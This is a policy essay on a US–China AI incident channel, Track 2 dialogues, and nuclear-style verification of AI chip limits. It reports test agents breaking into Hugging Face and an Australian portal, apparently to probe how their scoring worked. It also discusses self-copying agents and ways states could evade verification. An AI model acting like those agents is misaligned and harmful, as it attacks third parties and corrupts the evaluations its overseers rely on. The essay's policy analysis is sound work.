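On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). He kept the dispute over American chip exports out of the proposal. President Xi began a state visit to Washington three days later, and by the end of the visit the two governments had agreed to set up a channel.

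On 25 September, the White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where "SI" is the administration's name for AI. China published nearly the same sentence the next day, with "AI" in place of "SI". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the new name, but China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The disagreement over the name has no practical effect, since both governments mean the same technology.

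More seriously, neither text defines an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, asked whether the term covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Bessent has suggested that future talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. A narrow definition might leave out the next kind of accident, while a broad one could produce so many reports of minor faults that urgent messages are missed. War on the Rocks (2026) points out that the agreement also has no means of enforcement or verification. The published wording gives no deadline for a reply.

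It also does not identify who will answer. The US and Chinese governments held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, led on the American side by a White House official and an acting State Department envoy. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that this channel did not continue after the change of government in Washington. Brookings describes the meeting as a mismatch, because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials. An AI incident would require both kinds of people at each end, since an engineer can interpret the logs but cannot speak for the armed forces.

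The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November seems to have settled none of this. Apart from the disputed understanding on human control, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). The published accounts do not define an incident, name an office or give an opening date for the channel.

Relations then worsened. Martin reports in *Trump admin warns on rising risks as China rules target supply chains* that by the end of November the United States had announced new 20 per cent tariffs on Chinese goods and warned American companies about the risks of doing business in China. Trump was due to host Xi again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. If trade disputes can stall the channel before it opens, they could also lead one side to stop answering it later.

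### An AI agent in another country's power grid

AI agents, programs that carry out tasks online with little supervision, have already broken into systems that their developers did not mean them to attack. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, agents from the American laboratory OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

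OpenAI has also acknowledged that its AI agents hacked into an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times. Australia, an American ally, had little reason to suspect a deliberate attack, but China would have more reason to suspect one. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, called an AI hotline a step in the right direction for such cases. He warned that neither Washington nor Beijing has a clear way to assure the other that an intrusion by its AI agents is not an attack.

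As an invented example, operators of a regional power grid in China find an intruder in their control system at two in the morning. The traffic comes from servers in Virginia. An American laboratory had told an agent to practise on a simulated grid, and the agent has found its way to a real one. Both countries have warships near Taiwan that week, and Chinese officers know that an attack on the power supply could be the first move in a war. A working channel would have to carry roughly these messages:

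1. Beijing asks, within the first hour. As the victim, it may be the only government that knows anything is wrong. Its message gives the times, the server addresses and the affected systems, and asks Washington to stop the activity.
2. Washington acknowledges, within minutes. An honest reply would be that officials do not yet know the cause, that they are searching for it, and that the United States has not begun an attack. A technical duty officer could not promise the last part, because they might not know about secret operations. Someone who can check with the military and intelligence agencies, such as the national security adviser, would have to approve it.
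3. Washington reports that the agent has stopped, ideally within a few hours. Officials first have to find out who is renting the servers. The laboratory then has to identify the agent, cut its network access and preserve its logs.
4. Washington sends the technical details, the same day. These include the agent's original task, the passwords it took, the Chinese systems it reached and any copies it made of itself.
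5. Both governments share what their investigators find, over the following weeks.

The July attack suggests that the third step would take the longest. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents a week after it ended and four days after Hugging Face made it public. A link that delivers messages in seconds is of limited use if the recipient does not know the answer for a week. Laboratories could shorten the delay by keeping better records of what their agents do, and governments could require them to report an escape within hours.

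China would also have to decide how much of the American account to believe.

| American claim | What China could check | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The agent came from this laboratory | Whether the laboratory's logs match the grid's own records | Whether someone else had taken over the laboratory's systems |
| The agent has stopped | Whether the traffic ends | Whether copies or hidden entry points remain |
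| It was an accident | Whether the agent's actions fit its supposed task | Whether an intelligence service had prepared a cover story |
| No attack is under way | Whether American forces are preparing for war | Whether an attack could come without visible preparation |

Claims about intent would be the hardest to verify. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated the July attack and concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked. An independent inquiry like this could help persuade China that an intrusion was accidental, but the US government would hesitate to show Chinese investigators the inner workings of an advanced American model.

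The most persuasive evidence would be information that a real attacker would want to keep secret. If Washington listed every stolen password and hidden entry point, China could disable them all, and any intelligence service behind the intrusion would lose its access. Washington could hold a few back, but if China found them, it would have strong grounds to distrust everything else Washington had said.

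A dishonest government could exploit the channel by hacking a rival's grid and blaming a runaway agent if caught. It could also make that claim in a press statement, so this risk exists without a channel. A victim that described what it had seen would also reveal how well it can detect intruders. Beijing could limit this problem by leaving out how it found the agent.

The channel would help most against AI-driven escalation, by giving the country that was harmed an explanation it could check before retaliating. It could also help with loss of control, because neither government could remove an agent that had copied itself onto servers in both countries without the other's help. But it would not prevent a laboratory from building such an agent or letting it escape.

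### Whether nuclear and AI messages should share a channel

Washington and Moscow have already used nuclear channels for other dangers. In 1987 they agreed to set up nuclear risk reduction centres in the US State Department and the Soviet defence ministry to exchange official messages. They extended the centres' work to cyber crises in 2013, according to War on the Rocks. On 31 October 2016 President Obama used the hotline to warn President Putin about cyber-enabled interference in the American election. Leaders will therefore use such a link when nuclear weapons are not involved, though Obama's use of it is not evidence that the warning changed what Russia did.

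Having the same office handle AI incidents has practical advantages. It already has staff on duty at night, and it should survive a change of government better than a channel that depends on a few political appointees. A nuclear emergency and an AI incident could also be the same event, for example if an AI agent corrupted an early-warning system. Separate offices might then send conflicting accounts of it.

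But AI incidents could be far more frequent than nuclear ones, and a busy crew might overlook an important message. A report of a minor intrusion might also alarm its readers because it arrived on a nuclear line. The greatest danger is that an AI agent could break into the channel and cut off nuclear messages when both governments needed them.

One office with two separate links would avoid most of these problems. The same duty officers would monitor both links, but AI reports would travel over their own network and reach the nuclear link only if they exceeded an agreed severity. Engineers on call could handle the technical details.

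The United States and China have no pair of risk reduction centres to extend, so they would have to build this arrangement from scratch. They have an opportunity because the September summit also promised faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The two offices could start with routine traffic, such as daily test messages and advance notice of large trials of hacking agents. Washington would then learn whether anyone in Beijing replies well before a crisis.

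## US–China dialogues on nuclear weapons and AI

American and Chinese specialists have discussed nuclear weapons with each other for more than two decades, and AI since about 2019. Diplomats sort such talks into Track 1, between officials; Track 2, between outside experts such as academics and retired officers; and Track 1.5, which includes both. In September 2026 the two governments opened an official dialogue on AI.

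### How talking could lower risk

American strategists usually use "deterrence" to mean persuading an enemy not to act. The standard Chinese translation, *weishe*, can also mean threatening an enemy into acting, so a Chinese reader may see a threat that an American writer did not intend. In 2008, American and Chinese scientists published a glossary of about 1,000 nuclear terms to prevent such misunderstandings.

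AI needs similar work. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and discussed human involvement in military AI, Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* pointed out that Washington had not explained whether a commander must approve a whole operation or each strike within it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* added that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major. Outside experts could work through the possible answers before officials have to commit to one.

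Talks can also correct false beliefs about what the other side intends. If American planners wrongly thought that China was about to automate its nuclear launch decisions, they might rush to automate their own. A Chinese expert could explain why they were mistaken, although the Americans would have to consider that the expert might be misinformed or lying.

Personal contacts matter most when governments stop speaking, because people who have met for years may still answer each other's messages. Outside experts can also draft an agreement that neither government is ready to propose, and officials can adopt it when it becomes politically possible. In both cases, someone with authority eventually has to act on what the participants learned.

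### Pugwash and two arms-control treaties

The Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957, brought Western and Soviet scientists together to discuss nuclear weapons. They won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995 and remain the standard example of successful Track 2 diplomacy. Historians can trace part of their influence on two treaties.

In negotiations over a nuclear test ban, the United States wanted to send inspectors to the Soviet Union because seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Soviet leaders suspected the inspectors would be spies. At a Pugwash meeting in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic recording stations, or "black boxes", that would need no foreign staff. On 19 December, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy offering to accept three such stations and two or three inspections a year.

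The black-box idea reached a head of government within four months, but it did not produce the treaty. The United States wanted at least seven inspections, and the two sides never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed in August 1963 did not cover underground tests, so it did not need black boxes. Informal contacts may even have done some harm, because Khrushchev believed from private conversations with Americans that two or three inspections would be enough, and he felt cheated when the United States asked for more.

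The other treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, limited missile defence. At a Pugwash meeting in India in early 1964, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that if one side built defences, the other would build more missiles to overwhelm them. Most Soviet delegates were unconvinced, and Premier Kosygin was still defending missile defences when he met President Johnson in 1967. The scientists kept making this case, both at Pugwash and in a smaller study group led by the Harvard chemist Paul Doty. The Soviet Union signed the treaty in May 1972.

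In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista used interviews and Soviet archives to argue that Soviet scientists carried the American argument to their leaders. Sceptics give more weight to money and technology. The defences around Moscow were expensive and worked poorly, and Soviet leaders feared that the Americans would build better ones. Both accounts could be right, since leaders who already wanted to leave an expensive race may have found the scientists' argument useful. There is good evidence that Pugwash spread the idea, but much weaker evidence that there would have been no treaty without Pugwash.

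### A modest success at sea

Official talks can make progress when the problem is narrow. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships regularly harassed each other, and in May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two successive days. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement required the two navies to keep clear of each other's formations, stop simulating attacks and signal their manoeuvres. Their officers then met every year to review any incidents.

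Sean Lynn-Jones, in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985), cited American estimates that serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 in the year to June 1983. The comparison cannot separate the agreement's effect from other changes in how the navies behaved. But US–Soviet relations were very poor by 1983, so better relations do not easily explain the drop.

Both navies wanted to avoid collisions, and each could see from its own ships whether the other was keeping its word. Either government would find it harder to tell whether a laboratory had skipped a promised AI safety test.

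The United States and China have held regular talks on maritime safety since 1998, but these began without detailed rules like those of 1972, and they did not prevent the collision near Hainan in 2001. According to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), the maritime group met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, and a group on crisis communications met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The two militaries are also working on a memorandum on accident prevention, but differing views within the American administration have slowed it. If the memorandum covered uncrewed ships and aircraft guided by AI, it could reduce the risk of AI-driven escalation as well as collisions between crewed vessels.

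### The Pacific Forum's nuclear dialogue

The Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, began an annual US–China dialogue on nuclear strategy in 2004. Officials attended in a private capacity, and US government agencies paid for much of the dialogue. The US government withdrew its funding in 2019, and the meetings stopped.

Founders Pledge, the charity adviser that studied hotlines, later gave the Pacific Forum $200,000 to restart the dialogues, as it describes in *Reduce Global Catastrophic Risks this Giving Season*. The participants then met in person for the first time in five years, and Founders Pledge extended its support into 2025, according to its *Reducing global risks*.

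That meeting took place in Shanghai in March 2024. Reuters reported in June that the Americans had asked whether China might threaten to use nuclear weapons if it were losing a war over Taiwan. The Chinese delegates replied that China could win without them. This answer might have corrected an exaggerated American fear, but a Chinese delegate would have good reason to give it whether or not it was true. It could also reveal a gap in Chinese thinking, because people who are certain of winning may not have considered what they would do if they were losing.

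Founders Pledge is a credible source on what it paid for. Its evidence that the dialogue would have collapsed without the grant is weaker, because another donor might have funded the dialogue and both accounts come from pages that promote its fund. Neither page includes a measure of how much the meetings reduced the risk of war.

The restarted dialogue kept one channel open when Beijing suspended official arms-control talks in July 2024 in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. American and Chinese officials had met for such talks in November 2023.

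### From scientists' statements to official AI talks

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the nearest AI equivalent of Pugwash. They bring together leading Chinese and Western scientists, including Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. The first meeting was in Britain in October 2023. At the second, in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed "red lines" for AI development. Under these, no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, help people build weapons of mass destruction, or carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. Later meetings in Venice and Shanghai dealt with emergency planning and human control.

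These red lines concern misuse and loss of control, which a dialogue on nuclear strategy barely addresses. If laboratories in both countries tested whether their models could copy themselves and stopped work on any that could, they might prevent an AI catastrophe unrelated to nuclear weapons. Historians can trace the black-box proposal from a conference to Khrushchev's letter, but nobody has published comparable evidence linking the scientists' red lines to a government's decision.

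At the official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology. The two sides issued no joint statement. Six months later, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This suggests that an unproductive meeting does not rule out later agreement, though it does not show that the Geneva talks led to this one.

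The current US–China AI Dialogue began in New York in September 2026 as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent led the American side, and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side. The two countries' leaders formally established the dialogue days later, along with the AI incident channel. ChinaTechNews reports that both sides promised another exchange, "by November 2026" in the American text and in November in the Chinese text.

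The next steps were hard to follow from outside. On 8 October, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. A spokeswoman referred the reporter to the responsible department, according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected them to discuss how to keep human judgment in command.

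The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News then reported that both sides had confirmed a meeting for 27 November. By early December there was no public confirmation that it had taken place. By contrast, China's commerce ministry announced the farm-trade talks of 23 and 24 November the day after they ended (News, *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade*, 2026). The AI meeting may have happened quietly, or the governments may have postponed it. They could also count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen on 19 November as the promised exchange, but that would be a poor substitute for a technical discussion of how to test AI models.

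### What evaluations have found

Researchers have evaluated Track 2 dialogues mainly by interviewing the people involved. *Talking to the Enemy* (Dalia Dassa Kaye, 2007), a RAND study that used this method, found that dialogues in the Middle East and South Asia could change how a small group of influential people thought about security, but rarely changed policy in the short term. Participants often struggled to spread new ideas at home, where contact with an enemy could damage their reputations. Interviews are a good way to learn how an idea spread, but participants have an interest in believing that their meetings mattered.

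In 2020, the Pacific Forum published David Santoro and Robert Gromoll's review of its own nuclear dialogue. They credited the dialogue with helping each side understand the other's concepts and worries, but it had not led to the sustained official talks that Washington wanted. Both men had inside knowledge of the dialogue, but their closeness to it makes their judgment less independent.

Peace workshops, a related activity, have been studied with stronger methods. Deepak Malhotra and Sumanasiri Liyanage (2005) studied young Sri Lankans who had attended a four-day workshop with members of other ethnic groups, and compared them with nominees whom organisers had left out because of budget cuts. A year later, the participants showed more empathy for the other group and gave more money to help its children. The comparison is fairly convincing, but students giving to charity are in a very different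 situation from generals planning a war.

Organisers could easily get better evidence from their meetings. Before each meeting, participants could privately write down what they thought the other side would do in several crises, then compare their answers with what the other side's experts said. Organisers could repeat the exercise a year later to see whether any correction had lasted. They could also keep dated records of each proposal so that researchers could later check whether officials had adopted it.

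### Objections and replies

War on the Rocks warns that negotiating confidence-building measures may become an end in itself and distract from their practical benefits. This is hard to detect from official summaries. Chinese accounts used almost the same phrase, "candid, in-depth and constructive", to describe September's trade round, November's farm talks and a political dialogue in Beijing on 12 November. The Incidents at Sea meetings avoided this problem because officers had a list of incidents to discuss. An AI dialogue could avoid it too by reviewing recent escapes by AI agents.

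Participants may also lack influence. The Beijing political dialogue included representatives of American parties and businesses alongside Chinese officials and academics, according to News' *China, US hold political dialogue as Xi set to host Trump* (2026). Such a group can discuss almost any topic but can't make binding commitments. Participants can also lose access to leaders, especially in Washington, where an expert close to one administration may be unwelcome in the next. Pugwash suggests that influence can take years to appear. Eight years passed between Ruina and Gell-Mann's paper and the missile-defence treaty, and AI may develop too quickly to allow that much time.

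Perry World House argues that the speed of AI research matters less than how quickly armed forces can adopt new tools, and that they do so slowly enough for an agreement made now to remain useful for years. This is plausible for nuclear command systems, but less reassuring about civilian laboratories, which can use a new model as soon as they have trained it.

The dialogues also carry a risk of espionage. Chinese delegates often have close ties to the state, and may report what they hear while revealing little. Soviet delegates at Pugwash had similar ties, which also let them carry ideas back to their leaders. Organisers of a nuclear dialogue can limit this risk by keeping secret plans out of the discussion. AI safety is harder to separate from AI capability, because a detailed method for finding a model's dangerous abilities could help someone use them. Experts could still compare test results,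 or agree on which dangers to test for, without sharing their methods.

Finally, if the two countries discuss AI and nuclear weapons together, a single dispute could stall both discussions. But some recent evidence suggests that combining the topics can help. Four months after China suspended official nuclear talks, it accepted the Lima statement, which concerned nuclear weapons but was presented as a statement about AI.

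The present AI dialogue is more exposed to trade disputes because it takes place within the economic negotiations, where the two governments also argue about tariffs and AI chips. Their trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, as Ng (2026) notes in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. One advantage of the arrangement is that Bessent and He have authority and meet often. But if the trade talks collapse, the AI talks could easily collapse too.

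### One dialogue or two

No single dialogue has demonstrably reduced both nuclear and AI risk. The Pacific Forum's talks and the International Dialogues on AI Safety share a method, but they involve different experts and cover different dangers. Founders Pledge has likewise funded the two subjects separately. Besides its Pacific Forum grant, it coordinated $300,000 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace to work on AI, including Track 2 talks on extreme risks. It also gave $429,000 for a twice-yearly forum, designed with the US National Academy of Sciences, where policymakers can compare unofficial dialogues among the great powers. That forum could help people in one field learn from the other, but its purpose is to coordinate dialogues.

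The closest candidate for a dialogue that reduced both risks is a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University began in 2019. Its participants have discussed military AI and worked on shared definitions of AI terms. The Lima statement is consistent with the kind of limit they were exploring, so they may have helped make it possible. However, no published record shows that its wording passed from their meetings to the two presidents, and the statement itself probably reduced the risk only slightly.

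The case for a joint dialogue is strongest where the two risks overlap. War on the Rocks describes a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the United States and China in spring 2026, during American operations against Iran. Preventing a repeat would require AI engineers, intelligence analysts and military officers to examine the same event. Treasury and trade officials now lead the AI dialogue, while defence officials run the talks on military crises, so neither dialogue includes everyone needed.

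## Using nuclear verification to check AI agreements

If talks ever produce a firm limit on AI, each government will want verification, meaning technical and procedural methods for checking that the other is keeping to it. The AI dialogue and incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 include no verification. Nuclear inspectors have more than 60 years of experience, and several researchers have proposed applying their methods to the specialised chips used to train AI.

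### Counting missiles under New START

New START, which expired in February 2026, limited weapons that were large, few in number and hard to hide. The United States and Russia checked each other's totals in four ways:

1. Declarations. Twice a year, each side gave the other a list of its long-range missiles, launchers and bombers, with locations and serial numbers.
2. Notifications. Between lists, each side reported changes, such as a missile leaving its base for repair.
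3. Inspections. Visitors arrived at short notice and named a base. The host told them how many warheads each missile there carried, and they picked one missile to check. The host opened its front end but put a soft cover over the warheads, so the visitors could count them without learning their design.
4. Satellites. Each side watched the other's bases from space, and both promised not to interfere, for example by putting nets over mobile missiles.

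Detailed declarations make lying harder. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that inspectors can disprove a false figure for one base by visiting it. To disprove a false national total, they would need to know about most of the country's bases.

New START has a good record, but no party is known to have tested the treaty by cheating on a large scale. Across the three US–Russian treaties with extensive inspections, Baker found only one allegation of serious secret cheating. The United States accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring, especially by satellites and other remote sensors, was adequate in that case.

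### Accounting for uranium and plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a different job. It checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not turning civilian nuclear material into bombs. Each country declares all its material, and inspectors audit the accounts much as they would audit a warehouse:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg, ships 150 kg and ends with 546 kg, then 4 kg is missing. This may not mean theft, because a plant that processes 800 kg a year with a 1 per cent measurement error could be off by 8 kg.

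The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make a bomb. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. Inspectors aim to detect the loss of a significant quantity within one month if the material is nearly ready for a weapon, three months if it is in spent fuel, and a year if it is low-enriched uranium. These deadlines roughly reflect how long a state would need to turn each material into a bomb.

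Seals and cameras reduce the work of inspection. If a seal is intact and the cameras recorded nobody opening the container, inspectors can rely on their previous count. Baker reports that the IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections and checked about 25,000 seals a year in 2019 and 2020.

He found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity from a site under these safeguards. States that wanted a bomb built secret sites instead. Iraq ran part of its weapons programme in buildings next to those inspectors visited, and outsiders learned how advanced it was only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then negotiated Additional Protocols, agreements that let inspectors visit undeclared places and swab surfaces for traces of nuclear material. Even with these powers, the work is slow. In 2021, the agency was still evaluating 60 of the 132 states with such agreements for undeclared material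 or activities.

### How far chips resemble uranium

Each part of the nuclear system has a rough counterpart in AI.

| Nuclear | AI | What they share | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium and plutonium | Advanced AI chips | Inspectors can count them, and they are hard to make | Companies use millions of chips for ordinary work |
| Enrichment plants | Large data centres | Both are big, fixed sites full of specialised equipment | A data centre can switch from permitted to forbidden work in minutes |
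| Nuclear tests | Training runs | Both can produce evidence of a new capability | A training run causes no shock wave and releases no particles |
| Warheads | Trained models | Both are the finished product | Anyone with access to a model can copy it |

Chips are easier to track than uranium in one respect, since inspectors could follow new chips from a handful of factories. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory those processors need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

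The comparison with nuclear tests is much weaker. A network of about 300 sensor stations detected all six of North Korea's known tests from outside the country, but a data centre carrying out a forbidden training run may look the same from outside as one running a chatbot for customers.

A finished model is also harder to contain than a warhead. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) fits on a portable drive if each parameter takes up one byte. Destroying the chips that trained the model would not remove copies of it.

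Inspectors would also have trouble measuring how dangerous a model is. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that independent experts can check against objective standards. No comparable method exists for detecting an AI model's harmful abilities before they cause harm. Researchers are trying to infer a model's abilities from its internal workings, but their methods do not yet give results that experts would generally accept.

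Most proposals therefore limit the amount of computation used in training, which is easier to measure but only loosely related to danger. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which set such a limit. The strictest would prohibit training with more than 10²⁴ operations, and the two loosest would allow up to 10²⁷, a thousand times as many.

The choice of limit determines what inspectors have to find. Nvidia's H100 is a widely used AI chip. If each one performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its theoretical maximum, a data centre would reach the limits in roughly these times:

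| H100 chips | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

Inspectors could ignore all but enormous sites if the limit were 10²⁷ operations, but a limit of 10²⁴ would require them to monitor even a room of 100 chips. If they visited a 10,000-chip site once a month, the IAEA's deadline for detecting diverted plutonium, they might arrive just after someone had finished a run of 10²⁵ operations and taken the model away.

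Better algorithms make verification harder each year. Suppose the computation needed for a dangerous ability halves annually (an invented rate). After a little over three years, 1,000 chips could do what once took 10,000. A treaty could lower its limit to keep up, but it would then cover many more sites and harmless projects. The IAEA has never faced this problem, because physics fixes the amount of plutonium a bomb needs within fairly narrow bounds.

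### Designs for checking what chips do

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out an early and influential design for checking AI agreements. Software built into each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model in its memory, which is a short number computed from the model that changes if the model changes but does not reveal its contents. The developer would keep a transcript of each training run, including its data, code and intermediate versions of the model. An inspector could choose a fingerprint, ask for the matching transcript and rerun part of the training to see whether it produced the recorded model. Governments would also track chips from the factory, so that nobody could collect enough unmonitored ones to train in secret.

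Two years later, Baker returned to the subject with colleagues from RAND and elsewhere in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). The paper draws on 18 expert interviews to describe six largely separate ways to check an agreement, each meant to provide evidence even if the others fail.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Chips record what they run, for confidential analysis | States may distrust the supplier, and insecure older chips may need replacing |
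| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Power meters and other sensors | Sensors estimate how much work the chips did, and trusted computers rerun samples of the declared work | A cheat could design code or data to fool the rerun |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations in private | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
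| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

The sensor layer closely resembles the IAEA's accounts of nuclear material. Inspectors would estimate the total work a data centre could have done and subtract the work its owner declared. Any remainder could be a secret job or, as in the plutonium plant, measurement error. At a site with 100,000 H100s, a 5 per cent error equals the work of 5,000 chips, which could perform 10²⁵ operations in about two months.

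Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence could start soon because they need little new technology. The three technical layers are much less ready, and Baker and colleagues warn that states could probably get around them until engineers make substantial progress. Engineers still have to find a way to confirm that a finished chip matches its published design, build tamper-proof enclosures for servers, and show that the data passing between chips can be used to prove which job the chips ran. Baker and colleagues propose pilot projects and teams of friendly attackers to find the flaws. Their working paper has not had formal peer review, and the solutions it describes are plausible but have not yet been shown to work in a real inspection.

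Scher and Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that states could probably verify many agreements even if they had to do so very soon, given strong political will and some cooperation from the inspected countries. But they say several projects would have to start early, including building data centres that both sides trust, registering existing chips and protecting models better against theft.

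Cruder checks might be enough while engineers develop better ones. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers how inspectors could prevent training on chips that developers still use to run existing models. Inspectors could require proof that declared tasks account for more than 95 per cent of the computation, or erase the chips' memory every few minutes, before new versions of a model could be copied out. The author guesses that developers would need at least a year to get around such checks, if they could at all. This guess assumes that AI is not rapidly speeding up AI research. That assumption looks risky if the technologists Kimball quotes are right that such research may soon be automated. The 95 per cent rule would also leave the owner of 100,000 chips with the equivalent of nearly 5,000 for secret work.

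### Checking 300 chips at random

Inspectors could not examine every chip, but random checks can be surprisingly effective. Suppose 1 per cent of a country's chips ran a forbidden job, and inspectors check 300 chosen at random. Each check has a 99 per cent chance of landing on an innocent chip. The chance that all 300 do so is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the chance of finding at least one guilty chip is:

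1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The total number of chips hardly matters. Checking 300 works about as well for 3 million chips as for 30,000, as long as 1 per cent are guilty. If only 0.1 per cent are guilty, 300 checks succeed about 26 per cent of the time. For a chance *p* of catching a violation that involves a fraction *f* of the chips, the number of checks needed is:

*n* = ln(1 − *p*) ÷ ln(1 − *f*)

Baker used this formula in 2023 to compare the cost of checking chips with the cost of nuclear inspections. He assumed that a serious violation would need 10,000 chips for a year and, to be cautious, that 2.5 billion chips worldwide could be used for such a violation. A 90 per cent chance of detection would require about 580,000 checks a year. He estimated that IAEA inspectors examine about 140,000 items a year in addition to the seals. By his calculation, the interruptions to data centres would cost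 0.006 per cent of world output, against 0.002 per cent for nuclear inspections.

Those figures are based on a deliberately pessimistic number of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, for which the same formula gives only about 4,700 checks. Neither figure includes the cost of designing secure chips or of the computing power needed for monitoring, and these could be much larger than the cost of the visits.

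The 95 per cent result depends on several assumptions, and a state that wanted to cheat would attack each of them:

- Every chip is on the list. Inspectors cannot draw a chip they do not know exists, so a secret data centre has no chance of selection.
- A check always recognises a guilty chip. If the owner can forge records so that checks catch only half of guilty chips, the chance of success falls to 78 per cent. If they catch one in ten, it falls to 26 per cent.
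- The records go back far enough. If chips keep no history, a month-long job is visible only while it runs, and one visit at a random time of year has about an 8 per cent chance of finding it.
- Inspectors pick individual chips. If the whole job sits in one of 100 equal rooms and they save time by checking three complete rooms, they have a 3 per cent chance of picking the right one.
- The owner cannot react to the choice. With enough warning, staff could swap a chip or alter its record, so inspectors need short notice and serial numbers that are hard to counterfeit.
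- Forbidden work looks different from permitted work. A developer could split one large training run into several that each stay under the limit, or describe it as weather forecasting.

Inspections could also wrongly implicate countries that comply. If a fault made 1 in 1,000 compliant chips appear to break the agreement, about 26 per cent of 300-chip inspections would produce at least one false alarm. Inspectors would need a second, independent check before telling a government that its rival had cheated.

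### Finding data centres that nobody declared

Early IAEA safeguards were weakest at detecting undeclared sites, and an AI agreement would probably have the same weakness. Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into monitoring known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the limit on computation falls.

The research group Epoch AI has traced the owners of 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips, but has located only about 15 per cent of the total in specific buildings. Its search covered only large sites, so a determined effort would locate more. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million chips, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for, enough to fill 100 data centres of 10,000 chips each.

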